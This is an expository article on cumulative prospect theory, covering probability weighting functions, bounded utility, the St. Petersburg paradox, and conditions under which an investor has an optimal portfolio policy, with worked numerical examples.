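# Probability weighting, bounded utility and the existence of an optimal policy

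## How a probability-weighting agent values risky options

In the standard theory of choice under risk, an agent multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Several other theories add probability weighting, in which the agent first converts the probabilities into decision weights that typically exaggerate rare events and play down likely ones. The best-known of these is cumulative prospect theory (CPT), which Tversky and Kahneman (1992) proposed in *Advances in Prospect Theory* as a description of how people choose. Researchers in mathematical finance have since asked what an investor with such preferences would do when choosing among infinitely many policies, where a policy is a complete plan of what to hold at every moment and in every circumstance.

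A probability-weighting agent may have no optimal policy. In one well-known case, ever larger gains bring ever more utility, and an agent that exaggerates rare events may be able to raise the value of its policies without limit. A ceiling on the utility of gains keeps the values of all policies below some finite number, but an optimal policy may still not exist. There may instead be an endless series of policies, each a little better than the one before, and none that is best. Rásonyi and Rodrigues (2013), in *Continuous-Time Portfolio Optimisation for a Behavioural Investor with Bounded Utility on Gains*, proved this for an investor who trades continuously in an idealised market. They found that whether an optimal policy exists depends on how heavily the investor weights rare losses, and not on the height of the ceiling.

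### Utility measured from a reference point

Cumulative prospect theory (CPT) departs from expected utility theory, in which an agent has a utility function that assigns a number to each outcome. The value of an option is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability, and the agent picks the option with the highest value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), expected utility theory is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, though infinite or unbounded value is one of four major challenges to it.

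CPT replaces probabilities with decision weights and applies utility to gains and losses instead of final wealth. The agent measures gains and losses from a reference point, often its current wealth. The reference point doesn't have to be a fixed sum. In the model of Rásonyi and Rodrigues, it can be the final value of another portfolio, so the same final wealth counts as a gain if that portfolio did badly and as a loss if it did well.

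Two functions then describe the agent's tastes. A gain of size x has utility u+(x), and a loss of size x has disutility u−(x). Both functions start at zero and increase with x, and the agent adds the first and subtracts the second. The existence results require little more than that, but Tversky and Kahneman also assumed that each extra dollar matters less the further the outcome is from the reference point, in either direction. They also assumed that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, which they called loss aversion.

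Gains are bounded if u+ never exceeds some fixed number M. Two examples are u+(x) = 1 − e^(−x) and u+(x) = 1 − 1/(1 + x), which both approach 1 as x grows but never reach it. A power function such as x^0.88 is unbounded, however slowly it grows, and so is a logarithm.

Bounding the utility of gains does not restrict u−, the disutility of losses. "Bounded utility" often means a function with a floor as well as a ceiling. For example, Luxenberg, Schiele and Boyd (2024), in *Portfolio Optimization with Cumulative Prospect Theory Utility via Convex Optimization*, computed portfolios using an exponential utility in which no gain is worth more than 1 and no loss has a disutility above 1. In the market that Rásonyi and Rodrigues studied, their theorem implies that no optimal policy exists if the disutility of losses is also bounded, whatever the weighting function.

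### Why the weights attach to cumulative probabilities

The simplest way to distort probabilities is to pass each one through a function w and multiply the result by the outcome's utility. Psychologists worked with models of this kind for decades, but an agent that values options this way can prefer one that is plainly worse.

Suppose a raffle has a hundred tickets, and option A pays $100 if ticket 1 or ticket 2 is drawn. Option B pays $100 for ticket 1 but only $99 for ticket 2. A is never worse than B and sometimes better, so A dominates B. Suppose also that the agent gives a 1% chance a weight of 0.055 and a 2% chance a weight of 0.081, the values implied by the 1992 estimates for gains. For simplicity, let utility equal dollars. A has one outcome, $100 with probability 2%, so its value is 0.081 × 100, or about 8.1. B has two outcomes with probability 1% each, so its value is 0.055 × 100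 + 0.055 × 99, or about 11. The agent therefore chooses B, because lowering one prize by a dollar splits a single outcome into two, and the agent gives two small probabilities more weight separately than together.

The error grows with the number of outcomes. Wakker (2023), in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger’s (2020) tests of rank dependence*, gives a lottery with one hundred equally likely outcomes, of which one is zero and the other ninety-nine are slightly above 1. The ninety-nine separate weights sum to about 5.5. After adjusting for the curvature of utility, the agent values this lottery the same as a sure 6.9, although the lottery's highest payoff is below 1.001.

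Rescaling the weights to sum to one does not preserve the idea that a weight depends only on its own probability. Diecidue and Wakker (2001) show in *On the Intuition of Rank-Dependent Utility* that if weights have that property and sum to one in every gamble, then w(p) = p and the agent maximizes expected utility. Merging two outcomes with probabilities p and q must leave the total at one, so w(p + q) = w(p) + w(q), and the only increasing function on the unit interval with w(1) = 1 that satisfies this equation is w(p) = p.

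To avoid this problem, the economist John Quiggin proposed in the early 1980s that an outcome's weight depend on its rank as well as its probability. Diecidue and Wakker illustrate this with a pessimist who faces three equally likely prizes of 30, 20 and 10. The pessimist might give half of the total weight to the 10 because it is the worst outcome, a third to the 20 and a sixth to the 30. If the 20 drops to 0, the 10 is no longer the worst outcome, so the pessimist gives it less weight even though its probability has not changed. To get this behaviour, we apply w to cumulative probabilities. The weight of an outcome is w applied to the probability of doing at least that well, minus w applied to the probability of doing strictly better.

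In the raffle, the $100 prize in option B keeps its weight of 0.055, while the $99 prize gets 0.081 − 0.055, or about 0.026. B is now worth slightly less than A (8.08 against 8.11), as it should be. The total weight of a prize stays the same however finely it is split.

It is not settled whether people actually weight outcomes by rank. The experiment that Wakker criticises found that decision weights did not change when an outcome changed rank. Wakker objects that the subjects faced many complicated choices over differences of a few dollars, too little to make them think, and that an earlier experiment with differences of at least €20 mostly did find rank dependence. The same article refers to a list of 59 published violations of prospect theory, so the descriptive evidence is mixed. Even if people do not weight outcomes by rank, the problem of an optimal policy needs cumulative weights for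 a mathematical reason. An investor's final wealth usually varies continuously. If one cuts a continuous distribution into n slices of probability 1/n and weights each slice separately, the weights add up to n·w(1/n). For the 1992 gain function, this sum is about 5.5 with a hundred slices and about 219 with a million, and it keeps growing, so the value of the portfolio would depend on the number of slices.

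### The formula, with one gamble worked through

Cumulative prospect theory (CPT) applies the cumulative method separately to gains, with a weighting function w+, and to losses, with a weighting function w−. Both functions increase from 0 to 1 on [0,1], mapping 0 to 0 and 1 to 1. CPT ranks gains from the largest down and losses from the most severe up, and accumulates probability in that order.

Let the possible gains be x₁ > x₂ > … > xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, and let the possible losses have sizes y₁ > y₂ > … > yₘ with probabilities q₁, …, qₘ. The value of the gamble is V = V+ − V−, where

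V+ = Σ u+(xᵢ) · [w+(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − w+(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁)]

V− = Σ u−(yⱼ) · [w−(q₁ + … + qⱼ) − w−(q₁ + … + qⱼ₋₁)]

The bracket is w+(p₁) for the most extreme gain and w−(q₁) for the most extreme loss. If both weighting functions leave every probability unchanged, the brackets equal pᵢ and qⱼ, and V is an ordinary expected utility. In a gamble with both gains and losses, the decision weights need not sum to one, because they come from two different functions.

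Suppose a gamble pays $1,000 with probability 1%, pays $100 with probability 1%, costs $500 with probability 1%, and otherwise changes nothing. The 1992 estimates give u+(x) = x^0.88, u−(x) = 2.25·x^0.88, w+(0.01) = 0.0553, w+(0.02) = 0.0811 and w−(0.01) = 0.0397.

- The utilities are u+(1000) = 436.5 and u+(100) = 57.5, and the disutility is u−(500) = 533.7.
- The $1,000 prize is the best gain, so its weight is 0.0553 and it contributes 24.1.
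- The $100 prize gets 0.0811 − 0.0553 = 0.0258 and contributes 1.5. Hence V+ is 25.6.
- The loss of $500 has weight 0.0397, so V− is 21.2.
- The value of the gamble is 25.6 − 21.2 = 4.4, and the agent accepts.

An agent with the same utilities but undistorted probabilities would compute 4.37 + 0.58 − 5.34, or about −0.4, and decline. The two agents choose differently because the weighting magnifies the 1% chance of the large prize more than the 1% chance of the loss.

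For continuous outcomes a sum will not do, and Rásonyi and Rodrigues write the value as an integral. If X is the agent's result measured from the reference point, X⁺ its gain (zero if it loses) and X⁻ the size of its loss (zero if it gains), then

V(X) = ∫₀^∞ w+(P{u+(X⁺) > t}) dt − ∫₀^∞ w−(P{u−(X⁻) > t}) dt

The first integral adds up utility in thin horizontal layers. The layer at level t contributes its thickness multiplied by the weighted probability that the utility of the gain exceeds t. In the gamble above, the probability of exceeding t is 2% for t below 57.5, 1% from there up to 436.5, and zero above that. The integral is therefore 0.0811 × 57.5 + 0.0553 × 379.0, or 25.6 again.

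### Three weighting functions and what they do near zero

Three families of weighting function do most of the work in this literature.

The power function is w(p) = p^β, with β > 0. If β is below 1, the function overweights every probability p between 0 and 1, giving it a weight greater than p, and if β is above 1, it underweights them all. This describes human behaviour poorly, since people appear to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, but it makes proofs and thresholds easy to read.

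Tversky and Kahneman used

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

with one value of γ for gains and another for losses. With γ below 1, at the values they estimated, it starts above the diagonal and crosses to below it somewhere past p = 0.3. It carries a technical trap: as *Non-Monotonicity of the Tversky-Kahneman Probability-Weighting Function* points out, for some parameter values the function is not increasing, and some outcomes then get negative weight. This happens only for γ well below the estimates.

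The psychologist Drazen Prelec derived another form from axioms about preferences. Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, proposes

w(p) = exp(−β·(−ln p)^α), with 0 < α < 1 and β > 0

When β = 1, the curve crosses the diagonal at 1/e (about 0.37) for every α, close to most empirical estimates of the crossing point. When α = 1, the formula reduces to the power function p^β.

The standard parameter values come from an experiment with 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. On each trial, a student compared a gamble, such as a 25% chance of $150 and otherwise $50, with each of a list of sure amounts on a computer. A second, finer list then narrowed down the sure amount worth as much as the gamble. A 5% chance of $100 was worth $14 to the median student, almost three times its expected value, and a 5% chance of losing $100 was as bad as a sure loss of $8. Tversky and Kahneman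 fitted the formulas to each student's answers. The median estimates were an exponent of 0.88 for the utility of both gains and losses, a loss-aversion factor of 2.25, and γ equal to 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. Those utilities are unbounded on both sides, so anyone who wants bounded utility for gains has to replace the utility function that was fitted together with the weights.

At a probability of 1%, the estimates imply a weight of about 0.055 for a gain and 0.040 for a loss. The table extends the calculation to probabilities as low as one in a million. Its Prelec row uses α = 0.65 and β = 1. Prelec plots this curve beside several published estimates and finds it remarkably close to them.

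| Weighting function | Weight at p = 0.01 | Weight at p = 0.000001 | Overweighting at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (expected utility) | 0.010 | 0.000001 | 1 times |
| Power, β = 0.69 | 0.042 | 0.000072 | 72 times |
| Tversky–Kahneman, losses, γ = 0.69 | 0.040 | 0.000072 | 72 times |
| Tversky–Kahneman, gains, γ = 0.61 | 0.055 | 0.000219 | 219 times |
| Prelec, α = 0.65, β = 1 | 0.067 | 0.00404 | 4,040 times |

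Weighting functions that nearly agree at 1% differ by a factor of more than fifty at one in a million. The weights at one in a million are extrapolations, because the smallest probability in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment was 1%, and they endorsed their formula only for probabilities between 5% and 95%.

Whether an optimal policy exists depends on how the weighting function behaves as p falls to zero. All three functions go to zero, but at different speeds. The power function falls at a rate set by its exponent. The Tversky–Kahneman function approaches p^γ, because its denominator tends to 1. At a probability of one in a million, its version for losses already matches the power function with exponent 0.69 to two digits. When the exponent is below 1, the ratio of weight to probability grows without limit for both functions.

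As p approaches zero, Prelec's function falls more slowly than any power function. For any exponent c > 0, the weight exceeds p^c once p is small enough, because ln w(p) is −β·(−ln p)^α, while the logarithm of p^c is −c·(−ln p), and with α below 1 the second eventually becomes more negative. With α = 0.65 and β = 1, the Prelec weight overtakes p^0.61 at p = 0.016, but it overtakes p^0.1 only below about 3 × 10^(−313), a probability too small to matter in practice. At small probabilities, a proportional change in p also has little proportional effect on the weight. Going from one chance in a million to two raises the Prelec weight by 20%, compared with 53% for the Tversky–Kahneman gain function and 100% for an undistorted probability.

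### When a finite limit is not a maximum

The supremum of a set of policies is the smallest number that no policy's value exceeds. A problem is well-posed if its supremum is finite. A well-posed problem is attainable if some policy's value equals the supremum, and any such policy is optimal.

An agent can have bounded utility and still have no best option. Suppose it may ask for any whole number n of dollars, and its utility is 1 − 1/(1 + n). The supremum of its utility is 1, but no request reaches it, because asking for one more dollar always gives higher utility.

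If the utility of a gain never exceeds M, the problem is automatically well-posed. No decision weight exceeds 1, so the first integral in the formula for V is at most M. The second integral can only lower the value, so every policy is worth at most M. Policies that risk sufficiently bad losses may be worth minus infinity, but they do not affect the supremum, and infinity minus infinity cannot arise.

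Attainability does not follow. The agent in the one-line example gets its money for nothing, so the failure may seem to depend on an unrealistic set of options. An investor with a budget must raise money to make a large gain almost certain, and one way is to promise to pay an enormous sum in circumstances that almost never occur. The budget then keeps the investor from approaching M only if those rare, enormous losses weigh enough in V. The test is whether w−(p)·u−(1/p), the weighted disutility of a loss of size 1/p that occurs with probability p, stays above some positive number as p falls to zero.

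Rásonyi and Rodrigues give two reasons to care whether an exact optimum exists, even though the agent can always find a policy within a millionth of the supremum. First, where no optimum exists, a maximising sequence (a sequence of policies whose values approach the supremum) usually tends towards extreme positions that no one could hold in practice and that make little economic sense. Second, numerical methods for finding a good policy seem to need the same mathematical property that normally guarantees an optimum, which is roughly that the candidate policies cannot diverge to infinity. Without it, there is little reason to expect a computer's successive answers to converge.

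## Unbounded gains: overweighting rare prizes can make value infinite

The classic argument for a ceiling on utility starts from a coin-tossing game. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, winning $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. A prize of 2^n dollars has probability 2^(−n), so each possible toss adds one dollar to the expected value, and the total is infinite. An agent that maximised expected money would give everything it owned to play once, but hardly anyone will pay more than a small sum. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, the game takes its name from the journal of the Imperial Academy of Sciences in Petersburg, where Daniel Bernoulli published a paper on it in the eighteenth century.

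Bernoulli's solution was a concave utility function, one whose slope falls as the amount rises. Suppose u(x) = x^0.88 and the agent does not distort probabilities. The prize on toss n then contributes 2^(0.88n) × 2^(−n) = 2^(−0.12n) to the value of the game. These contributions shrink as n grows and add up to about 11.5, the utility of a sure $16.

In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out that this works only because the prizes grow slowly enough. *Cumulative prospect theory and the St. Petersburg paradox* (Rieger and Wang, 2006) gives the example of a player with utility x^0.8, whose expected utility becomes infinite again if the game pays 4^n instead of 2^n. If a utility function has no ceiling, then for every n some prize has a utility of at least 2^n, and a game that offers such a prize on toss n has infinite expected utility. Menger concluded that only an agent with bounded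 utility can compare all possible lotteries.

The economist Kenneth Arrow replied in 1974 that nobody can actually offer a lottery with an infinite expected value, so expected utility only needs to be finite for lotteries with a finite one. Any concave utility function meets this condition because it lies below some straight line a + bx, so expected utility is at most a plus b times the expected payoff. Economists who disliked bounded utility could therefore avoid it, as long as their agents did not distort probabilities.

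### Concave utility is not enough for a weighting agent

Blavatskyy, in *Back to the St. Petersburg Paradox?*, worked out what happens to the original game under cumulative prospect theory. The player wins at least 2^n dollars if the first n − 1 tosses all land tails, which has probability 2^(1−n). The prize of 2^n therefore has the decision weight w+(2^(1−n)) − w+(2^(−n)). At small probabilities the Tversky–Kahneman function is close to p^γ, so this weight is close to (2^γ − 1)·2^(−γn). With utility x^α, the prize on toss n contributes about

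(2^γ − 1) · 2^((α − γ)n)

The sum of these contributions is finite if and only if α < γ. The utility of the prizes must grow more slowly than their weights shrink, so utility must be concave relative to the weighting function, not just concave in the ordinary sense (α < 1).

The 1992 estimates, α = 0.88 and γ = 0.61, are far from satisfying the condition. Each contribution is about 21% larger than the one before, so the agent would pay any sum to play. Of the eight experimental studies that Blavatskyy tabulates, only two satisfy the condition: Camerer and Ho (1994), with α = 0.37 and γ = 0.56, and Wu and Gonzalez (1996), with α = 0.52 and γ = 0.71. In the other six, the estimates of α range from 0.76 to 1 and those of γ from 0.30 to 0.76.

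Probability weighting can make an agent pay far more than the game's expected value even when the number of tosses is finite. Sejdiu (2019) caps the prize at 2^30 dollars, about a billion, in *Paradoxes, Prices, and Preferences*, a thesis whose chapter on this problem Maik Dierkes co-wrote. The capped game has an expected value of $31, but an agent with the 1992 parameters would pay $2,899.88 for it.

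Arrow's defence also fails, because Rieger and Wang proved that a lottery with a finite expected value can have an infinite CPT value even when the utility function is strictly concave. Their example is a prize with a power-law tail. Suppose the prize is always at least $1 and exceeds x dollars with probability x^(−k), for some k above 1. Its expected value is k/(k − 1). The probability that its utility exceeds t is t^(−k/α), so the weighted probability is about t^(−kγ/α) for large t, and the integral that defines V+ is infinite whenever k is at most α/γ. With the 1992 estimates, α/γ is 1.44, so a prize with k = 1.2 has an expected value of only $6, but the agent prefers it to any fixed sum of money. If α < γ, no lottery with a finite expected value has an infinite CPT value.

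Prelec's weighting function falls more slowly than any power of p, so no positive exponent α is small enough to satisfy the condition. An agent with power utility and Prelec weights therefore gives infinite value to every prize with a power-law tail, however thin.

### A claim with a finite price and an infinite value

Such lotteries matter to investors mainly because they can be bought, at least in an idealised market, as Jin and Zhou (2007) showed in *Behavioral Portfolio Selection in Continuous Time*. Their market is complete, which means that investors can produce essentially any payoff by trading, provided they can afford the price. A payoff X costs E[ρX], the average of ρ times X. Here ρ is the state-price density, which is the market price of one dollar paid in a given state of the world, divided by the probability of that state. It is typically high after a crash and low after a boom.

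Jin and Zhou take an investor with utility u+(x) = √x and weighting function w+(p) = p^(1/4). They rank the states by ρ and let Z be the rank, a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, with the cheapest states near 0. The investor considers the claim

X = Z^(−1/2) − 1

which pays enormous sums in the very cheapest states. It pays more than x with probability (1 + x)^(−2), and its expected payoff is $1. Its price is finite too. Jin and Zhou show this with a standard inequality (Hölder's), which gives an upper bound of 4^(2/3)·(E[ρ³])^(1/3) − E[ρ]. There is also a simpler reason. The claim pays most where dollars are cheapest, so with an interest rate of zero it costs no more than its expected payoff of $1.

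For an investor who did not distort probabilities, this claim would be worth as much as a sure 62 cents, because the probability that √X exceeds y is (1 + y²)^(−2), which integrates to π/4 over y ≥ 0. The weighting function replaces this probability with its fourth root, (1 + y²)^(−1/2), which is close to 1/y when y is large. The integral of 1/y grows logarithmically without bound, so V+(X) is infinite.

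The claim's value grows slowly as the cap on its payoff rises, but even a capped claim is worth far more to the investor than its price. The investor values the claim as much as a sure $58 if the payoff stops at $1 million, and about $210 if it stops at $1 trillion. In both cases the price is at most $1 at zero interest. An investor without the money can borrow it, because repaying a fixed loan has finite disutility. Jin and Zhou conclude that the investor's problem is ill-posed, meaning that its supremum is infinite, whenever some non-negative claim has a finite price and an infinite value.

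### What a trader with power functions needs

The investor also chooses how to pay for its gains, so the loss side of its preferences matters too. Rásonyi and Rodrigues (2012), in *Optimal Portfolio Choice for a Behavioural Investor in Continuous-Time Markets*, found conditions for the case in which all four functions are powers: u+(x) = x^α, u−(x) = x^β, w+(p) = p^γ and w−(p) = p^δ, with every exponent above 0 and at most 1. The problem is well-posed only if

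α < β and α/γ ≤ 1 ≤ β/δ

If the two inequalities around 1 are strict, the conditions are also sufficient.

To see why α must be below β, suppose that a dollar paid if event A happens costs 50 cents, as does a dollar paid if it does not. The investor can buy n dollars on A and sell n dollars on the opposite event, at no net cost. The value of this bet is n^α·P(A)^γ − n^β·(1 − P(A))^δ. If α exceeds β, the first term eventually outgrows the second, so the investor can raise the bet's value without limit by increasing n.

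The inequality α/γ ≤ 1 matches Blavatskyy's condition except at the boundary, α = γ. There the St. Petersburg game still has infinite value, but its market price is normally infinite too, so the trader cannot simply buy it. The trader's problem is undecided in this case.

The inequality 1 ≤ β/δ pushes the other way. On the gain side, the agent must not overweight small probabilities too strongly, which keeps γ up. On the loss side it must overweight them strongly enough, which keeps δ down. Jin and Zhou's result for undistorted losses (δ = 1) explains why. Suppose the investor needs n dollars and promises repayment only in states where ρ is above n². A dollar promised in such states raises more than n² times the probability of having to pay it, so the expected loss is at most 1/n. With undistorted probabilities and a concave u−, the disutility is at most u−(1/n), which vanishes as n grows.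 The investor raises more and more money at less and less cost to itself and spends it on gains. Rásonyi and Rodrigues accordingly find the problem ill-posed for every β below 1 if δ = 1. (Bounded gains replace this inequality by the near-zero condition on w−(p)·u−(1/p).)

The conditions for gains and losses are easy to mix up. Rieger and Wang recommend α < γ for gains and β < δ for losses so that every lottery with a finite expected value has a finite CPT value. This makes sense for a single lottery, because the loss condition rules out a value of minus infinity. For the trader, however, β < δ is exactly the case in which the supremum is infinite. Unless the possibility of a rare, enormous loss can make a policy unacceptable, the trader will sell as much of that risk as possible.

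Rásonyi and Rodrigues state that their results also hold for the Tversky–Kahneman functions with trivial modifications, so the 1992 estimates can be substituted directly into the conditions.

| Condition | 1992 estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| α < β | 0.88 and 0.88 | Fails |
| α/γ ≤ 1 | 0.88/0.61 = 1.44 | Fails |
| β/δ ≥ 1 | 0.88/0.69 = 1.28 | Passes |

The failure in the top row is less serious. If α = β, the value of the 50-cent bet is n^α times a fixed number, and the bet is a money machine only if that number is positive. With the 1992 weights and a loss-aversion factor of 2.25, this requires A to have a true probability of about 0.79 or more, so the failure depends on how favorable the market price is. Slightly different estimates would also remove it, such as the α = 0.89 and β = 0.92 that Rieger and Wang report from Abdellaoui (2000). The problem with rare gains is much more robust,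 since the same study found γ = 0.60, which gives α/γ = 1.48.

### Selling gambles to such an agent

If an agent values some gambles without limit, a firm can profit by selling them to it. *Risk-neutral firms can extract unbounded profits from consumers with prospect theory preferences* (Azevedo and Gottlieb, 2012) shows that a firm that cares only about expected profit can make that profit as large as it likes by offering a gamble to such consumers. The result holds under conditions that virtually all functional forms in the literature satisfy.

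Suppose the firm offers one chance in a thousand of winning $310 and otherwise takes $1. Under the 1992 functions, the prize has a weight of 0.01445 and a utility of 155.7, for a product of 2.25. The loss has a weight of 0.988 and a disutility of 2.25, for a product of 2.22. The consumer therefore accepts, and the firm earns 69 cents on average. If the firm multiplies both amounts by a million, both products grow by the same factor, because utility and disutility have the same exponent. The consumer accepts again, and the firm's expected profit is now about $689,000.

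The firm also has no best offer, because it can always make a larger one. Azevedo and Gottlieb show that for any lottery there is another that makes both the firm and the consumer better off by their own preferences. As a result, standard models of monopoly and competition have no equilibrium, and no allocation is Pareto optimal, meaning that any allocation can be changed to benefit one party without harming the other.

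The argument also works without curved utility. In *Risk Robust Mechanism Design for a Prospect Theoretic Buyer*, Liu, Miller and Psomas assume that the buyer has linear utility and a single weighting function for all outcomes, ranked from worst to best. Even mild overweighting then makes some bet with a negative expected value look attractive to the buyer, and because utility is linear, the seller can scale the bet up by any factor. To turn the bet into a sale, the seller gives the goods to any buyer who takes it.

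The theorem is least realistic in assuming that consumers have unlimited money. Hinnosaar (2016) argues in *On the impossibility of protecting risk-takers* that when budgets are finite, the budget limits the seller's profit far more than the value of the goods does. A finite budget therefore seems to give the buyer little protection.

Hinnosaar's main result shows that a seller can exploit an agent with rare, enormous losses as well as with large prizes. The buyers maximise expected utility, and each extra dollar they lose hurts them less than the one before, with the added harm approaching zero. The seller runs an auction in which the winner usually gets the object free but with a small probability pays an enormous sum. The buyer gains nothing beyond the object, so a ceiling on the utility of gains would not protect them. An agent that overweights rare losses strongly enough would refuse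 to bid.

### A weighting function with a finite slope at zero

Rieger and Wang list four ways to avoid infinite values. One can admit only lotteries whose large prizes become exponentially unlikely, but an agent that searches for the best lottery may be drawn towards the excluded ones. One can require α < γ, but most estimates don't satisfy this condition. One can also put a ceiling on utility. Rieger and Wang themselves propose changing the weighting function so that its slope at zero is finite.

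The slope matters because it limits overweighting. If w+(p) is never more than C times p, then V+ is never more than C times the expected utility of the gains, and Arrow's argument applies as before. The simplest version of Rieger and Wang's function, which crosses the diagonal at one half, is

w(p) = (4 − 4b)p³ − (6 − 6b)p² + (3 − 2b)p, with 0 < b < 1

Its slope at zero is 3 − 2b, so the agent never weights a probability at more than three times its actual value, while the 1992 functions have no such limit.

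This solves the problem of infinite value, but it loses behaviour that probability weighting was meant to explain. Tversky and Kahneman report a fourfold pattern of attitudes to risk, in which people seek risk when the chance of a gain is low and avoid it when the chance of a loss is low, so they buy both lottery tickets and insurance. A ticket with one chance in a million of winning $1 million has an expected value of $1. With the 1992 utilities and weights, the agent would pay about $28 for it. With the same utilities and Rieger and Wang's function, the agent would pay at most 21 cents. Pfiffelmann argues more generally in *How to solve the St Petersburg Paradox in Rank-Dependent Models?* that CPT no longer accounts for both gambling and insurance under either Blavatskyy's restriction or Rieger and Wang's function. Pfiffelmann's alternative keeps the slope finite but makes the overweighting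 stronger. A steep enough slope can restore risk seeking for tickets at one in a million, but it still disappears at some smaller probability.

Dierkes and Sejdiu argue that the conflict goes deeper than the choice of formula. They compare the St. Petersburg game with a version of the Allais paradox, a well-known pattern of choices that expected utility theory cannot explain. The agent chooses between $6,000 with probability p/2 and $3,000 with probability p. When p is 0.9 most people take the $3,000 option, and when p is 0.002 most take the $6,000 option. Under CPT, the agent takes the $6,000 option if

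w+(p/2)/w+(p) > u+(3000)/u+(6000)

If u+ is strictly concave, the right-hand side is greater than one half. If the weighting function has a finite positive slope at zero, the left-hand side approaches one half as p falls toward zero, so the agent eventually picks the safer option, which is the opposite of what people do.

The general theorem covers every continuous, strictly increasing weighting function and utility function. A finite price for the St. Petersburg game requires the limit of w+(p/2)/w+(p), as p falls to zero, to be no greater than the limit of u+(x/2)/u+(x) as x grows. For the Allais pattern to hold for arbitrarily large prizes, the first limit must be no smaller than the second. Both conditions could hold only if the limits were equal, and Dierkes and Sejdiu rule that out as well. For power utility and the 1992 weighting function, the two conditions are α < γ and α ≥ γ. The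 weak point is the assumption that the Allais pattern holds for arbitrarily large prizes. Allais used sums in the millions, but no experiment can test prizes of every size.

Dierkes and Sejdiu recommend a discontinuous function instead, such as w(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p for every p strictly between 0 and 1. With utility x^0.7, they calculate that the agent would pay about $6 for the St. Petersburg game. This solution is doubtful, because the function gives the best prize a weight of at least 0.1 however improbable it is. The endless game has no best prize, so their sum assigns that 0.1 to no outcome. If the prizes stop at 2^30 dollars, the top prize receives it, and the same agent would pay about $40 million for a game with an expected value of $31.

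Applying a finite slope to losses also does harm, because it makes w− behave like an undistorted probability near zero. The trader can then once again raise unlimited money by promising repayment in rare states. Hinnosaar likewise notes that Rieger and Wang's alternative functions do not stop the seller's unbounded profits. For an investor to have a finite supremum in this market, the finite slope should apply only to gains.

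### What a ceiling on gains changes

If u+ never exceeds some ceiling M, no claim has infinite value under any weighting function, because the supremum is at most M. Suppose an agent has the 1992 weights for gains and u+(x) = 1000·(1 − e^(−x/1000)), which is close to x for small amounts and never exceeds 1,000. This agent values the St. Petersburg game, with no cap on the prizes, as much as a sure $36. Jin and Zhou's claim also has a finite value when u+ is bounded.

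The agent still overpays for long shots. Suppose the same agent has a disutility of 2.25 per dollar lost and is offered a one-in-a-million chance of winning $10,000. The prize has a utility of almost 1,000 and a weight of 0.000219, so the agent will pay just under 10 cents for a ticket with an expected value of 1 cent. As the probability of winning approaches zero, the ratio of the price the agent will pay to the ticket's expected value grows without limit, because the slope of w+ at zero is infinite.

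The seller can no longer get a much higher price by raising the prize. If the prize is $1 billion instead of $10,000, the expected value of the ticket rises to $1,000, but the agent still pays less than 10 cents because it has almost no use for the extra money. The ceiling therefore limits how much the agent will give up for a long shot, but not how much it may promise to pay in rare states.

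## Bounded gains: rare losses must be weighted heavily enough

If ever larger and rarer promises weigh less and less in an investor's own valuation, it can always improve its policy by making another one. Rásonyi and Rodrigues proved that an investor with bounded gains has an optimal policy only if

lim inf w−(p) · u−(1/p) > 0 as p → 0

The near-zero condition requires the weighted disutility of losing 1/p with probability p to stay above some positive number as p falls to zero.

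The expected loss is one dollar for every p, so the product shows how the weighted disutility of that expected loss changes as the loss becomes rarer and larger. Suppose u−(x) = √x. Without probability weighting, a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million has a disutility of 0.001, compared with 1 for a sure loss of $1. With w−(p) = p^(1/4), the same gamble has a weighted disutility of about 32. As p falls further, the unweighted figure goes to zero and the weighted one grows without limit, so only the investor who weights probabilities satisfies the condition.

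### The market and its prices

The theorem assumes an idealised market in which the investor trades continuously, pays no transaction costs and is too small to move prices. The interest rate is zero, or equivalently all prices are discounted. The functions u+, u−, w+ and w− must be continuous and strictly increasing, but they need not be concave or smooth. If the reference point is the value of another portfolio, the investor can buy that portfolio first and treat the remaining money, which may be negative, as starting capital.

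Every policy in the proof has a worst possible loss, but no single limit on the investor's losses applies to all policies. The only restriction on trading rules out doubling strategies, in which a gambler keeps raising the stakes until they win and so seems to make money from nothing.

The investor must also be able to produce any payoff that depends only on the state-price density ρ and has a finite price. This condition is slightly weaker than market completeness. In their earlier paper on power functions, Rásonyi and Rodrigues describe a market that meets it even though it has more sources of randomness than stocks.

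A promise to pay in a state where ρ is high sells for a high price relative to its expected payoff. If ρ is above 100 throughout some event, a claim that pays $1 when the event happens costs more than 100 times its expected payoff. Buyers pay such prices for claims that pay out in a crash because they value money most then. If the interest rate is zero, the prices of $1 claims on all possible states add up to $1.

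Jin and Zhou give the formula for ρ in a market whose prices follow Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a random walk. For one stock with constant coefficients and zero interest, it is

ρ = exp(−θW − θ²T/2)

where T is the length of the investment period, W is the value of the Brownian motion at the end of it, and θ is the stock's average return divided by its volatility. The logarithm of ρ then has a normal distribution, so ρ is lognormal.

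The example below uses θ = 1 and T = 1, so ρ = exp(−W − 1/2), where W is a standard normal variable. If the stock's average return and volatility are both 100%, its price changes by a factor of exp(W + 1/2), which equals 1/ρ. So ρ is above 10 when the stock has lost more than 90% of its value, and above 100 when it has lost more than 99%. Few stocks are this volatile, but ρ has the same distribution for a stock with an average return of 8% and a volatility of 20% over six and a quarter years.

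The last two assumptions concern the distribution of ρ. It must be continuous, so that the investor can choose a set of states with any given probability. It must also be unbounded, meaning that for every number b, ρ exceeds b with positive probability. A lognormal ρ satisfies both assumptions. The proof relies heavily on unboundedness, which ensures that for any multiple, some insurance sells for more than that multiple of its expected payout.

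### Selling insurance against ever rarer crashes

Suppose the near-zero condition fails. Then there are arbitrarily small probabilities p at which the product w−(p)·u−(1/p) is arbitrarily close to zero. Take one such p, and choose b so that ρ exceeds b with probability exactly p. Call the states where ρ exceeds b the crash.

An investor with no starting capital sells insurance that pays out only in the crash, and sells enough of it to raise b/2 dollars. It spends the money on a claim that pays only if there is no crash. Since ρ is above b throughout the crash, each dollar of cover sells for at least bp. The investor therefore has to promise at most

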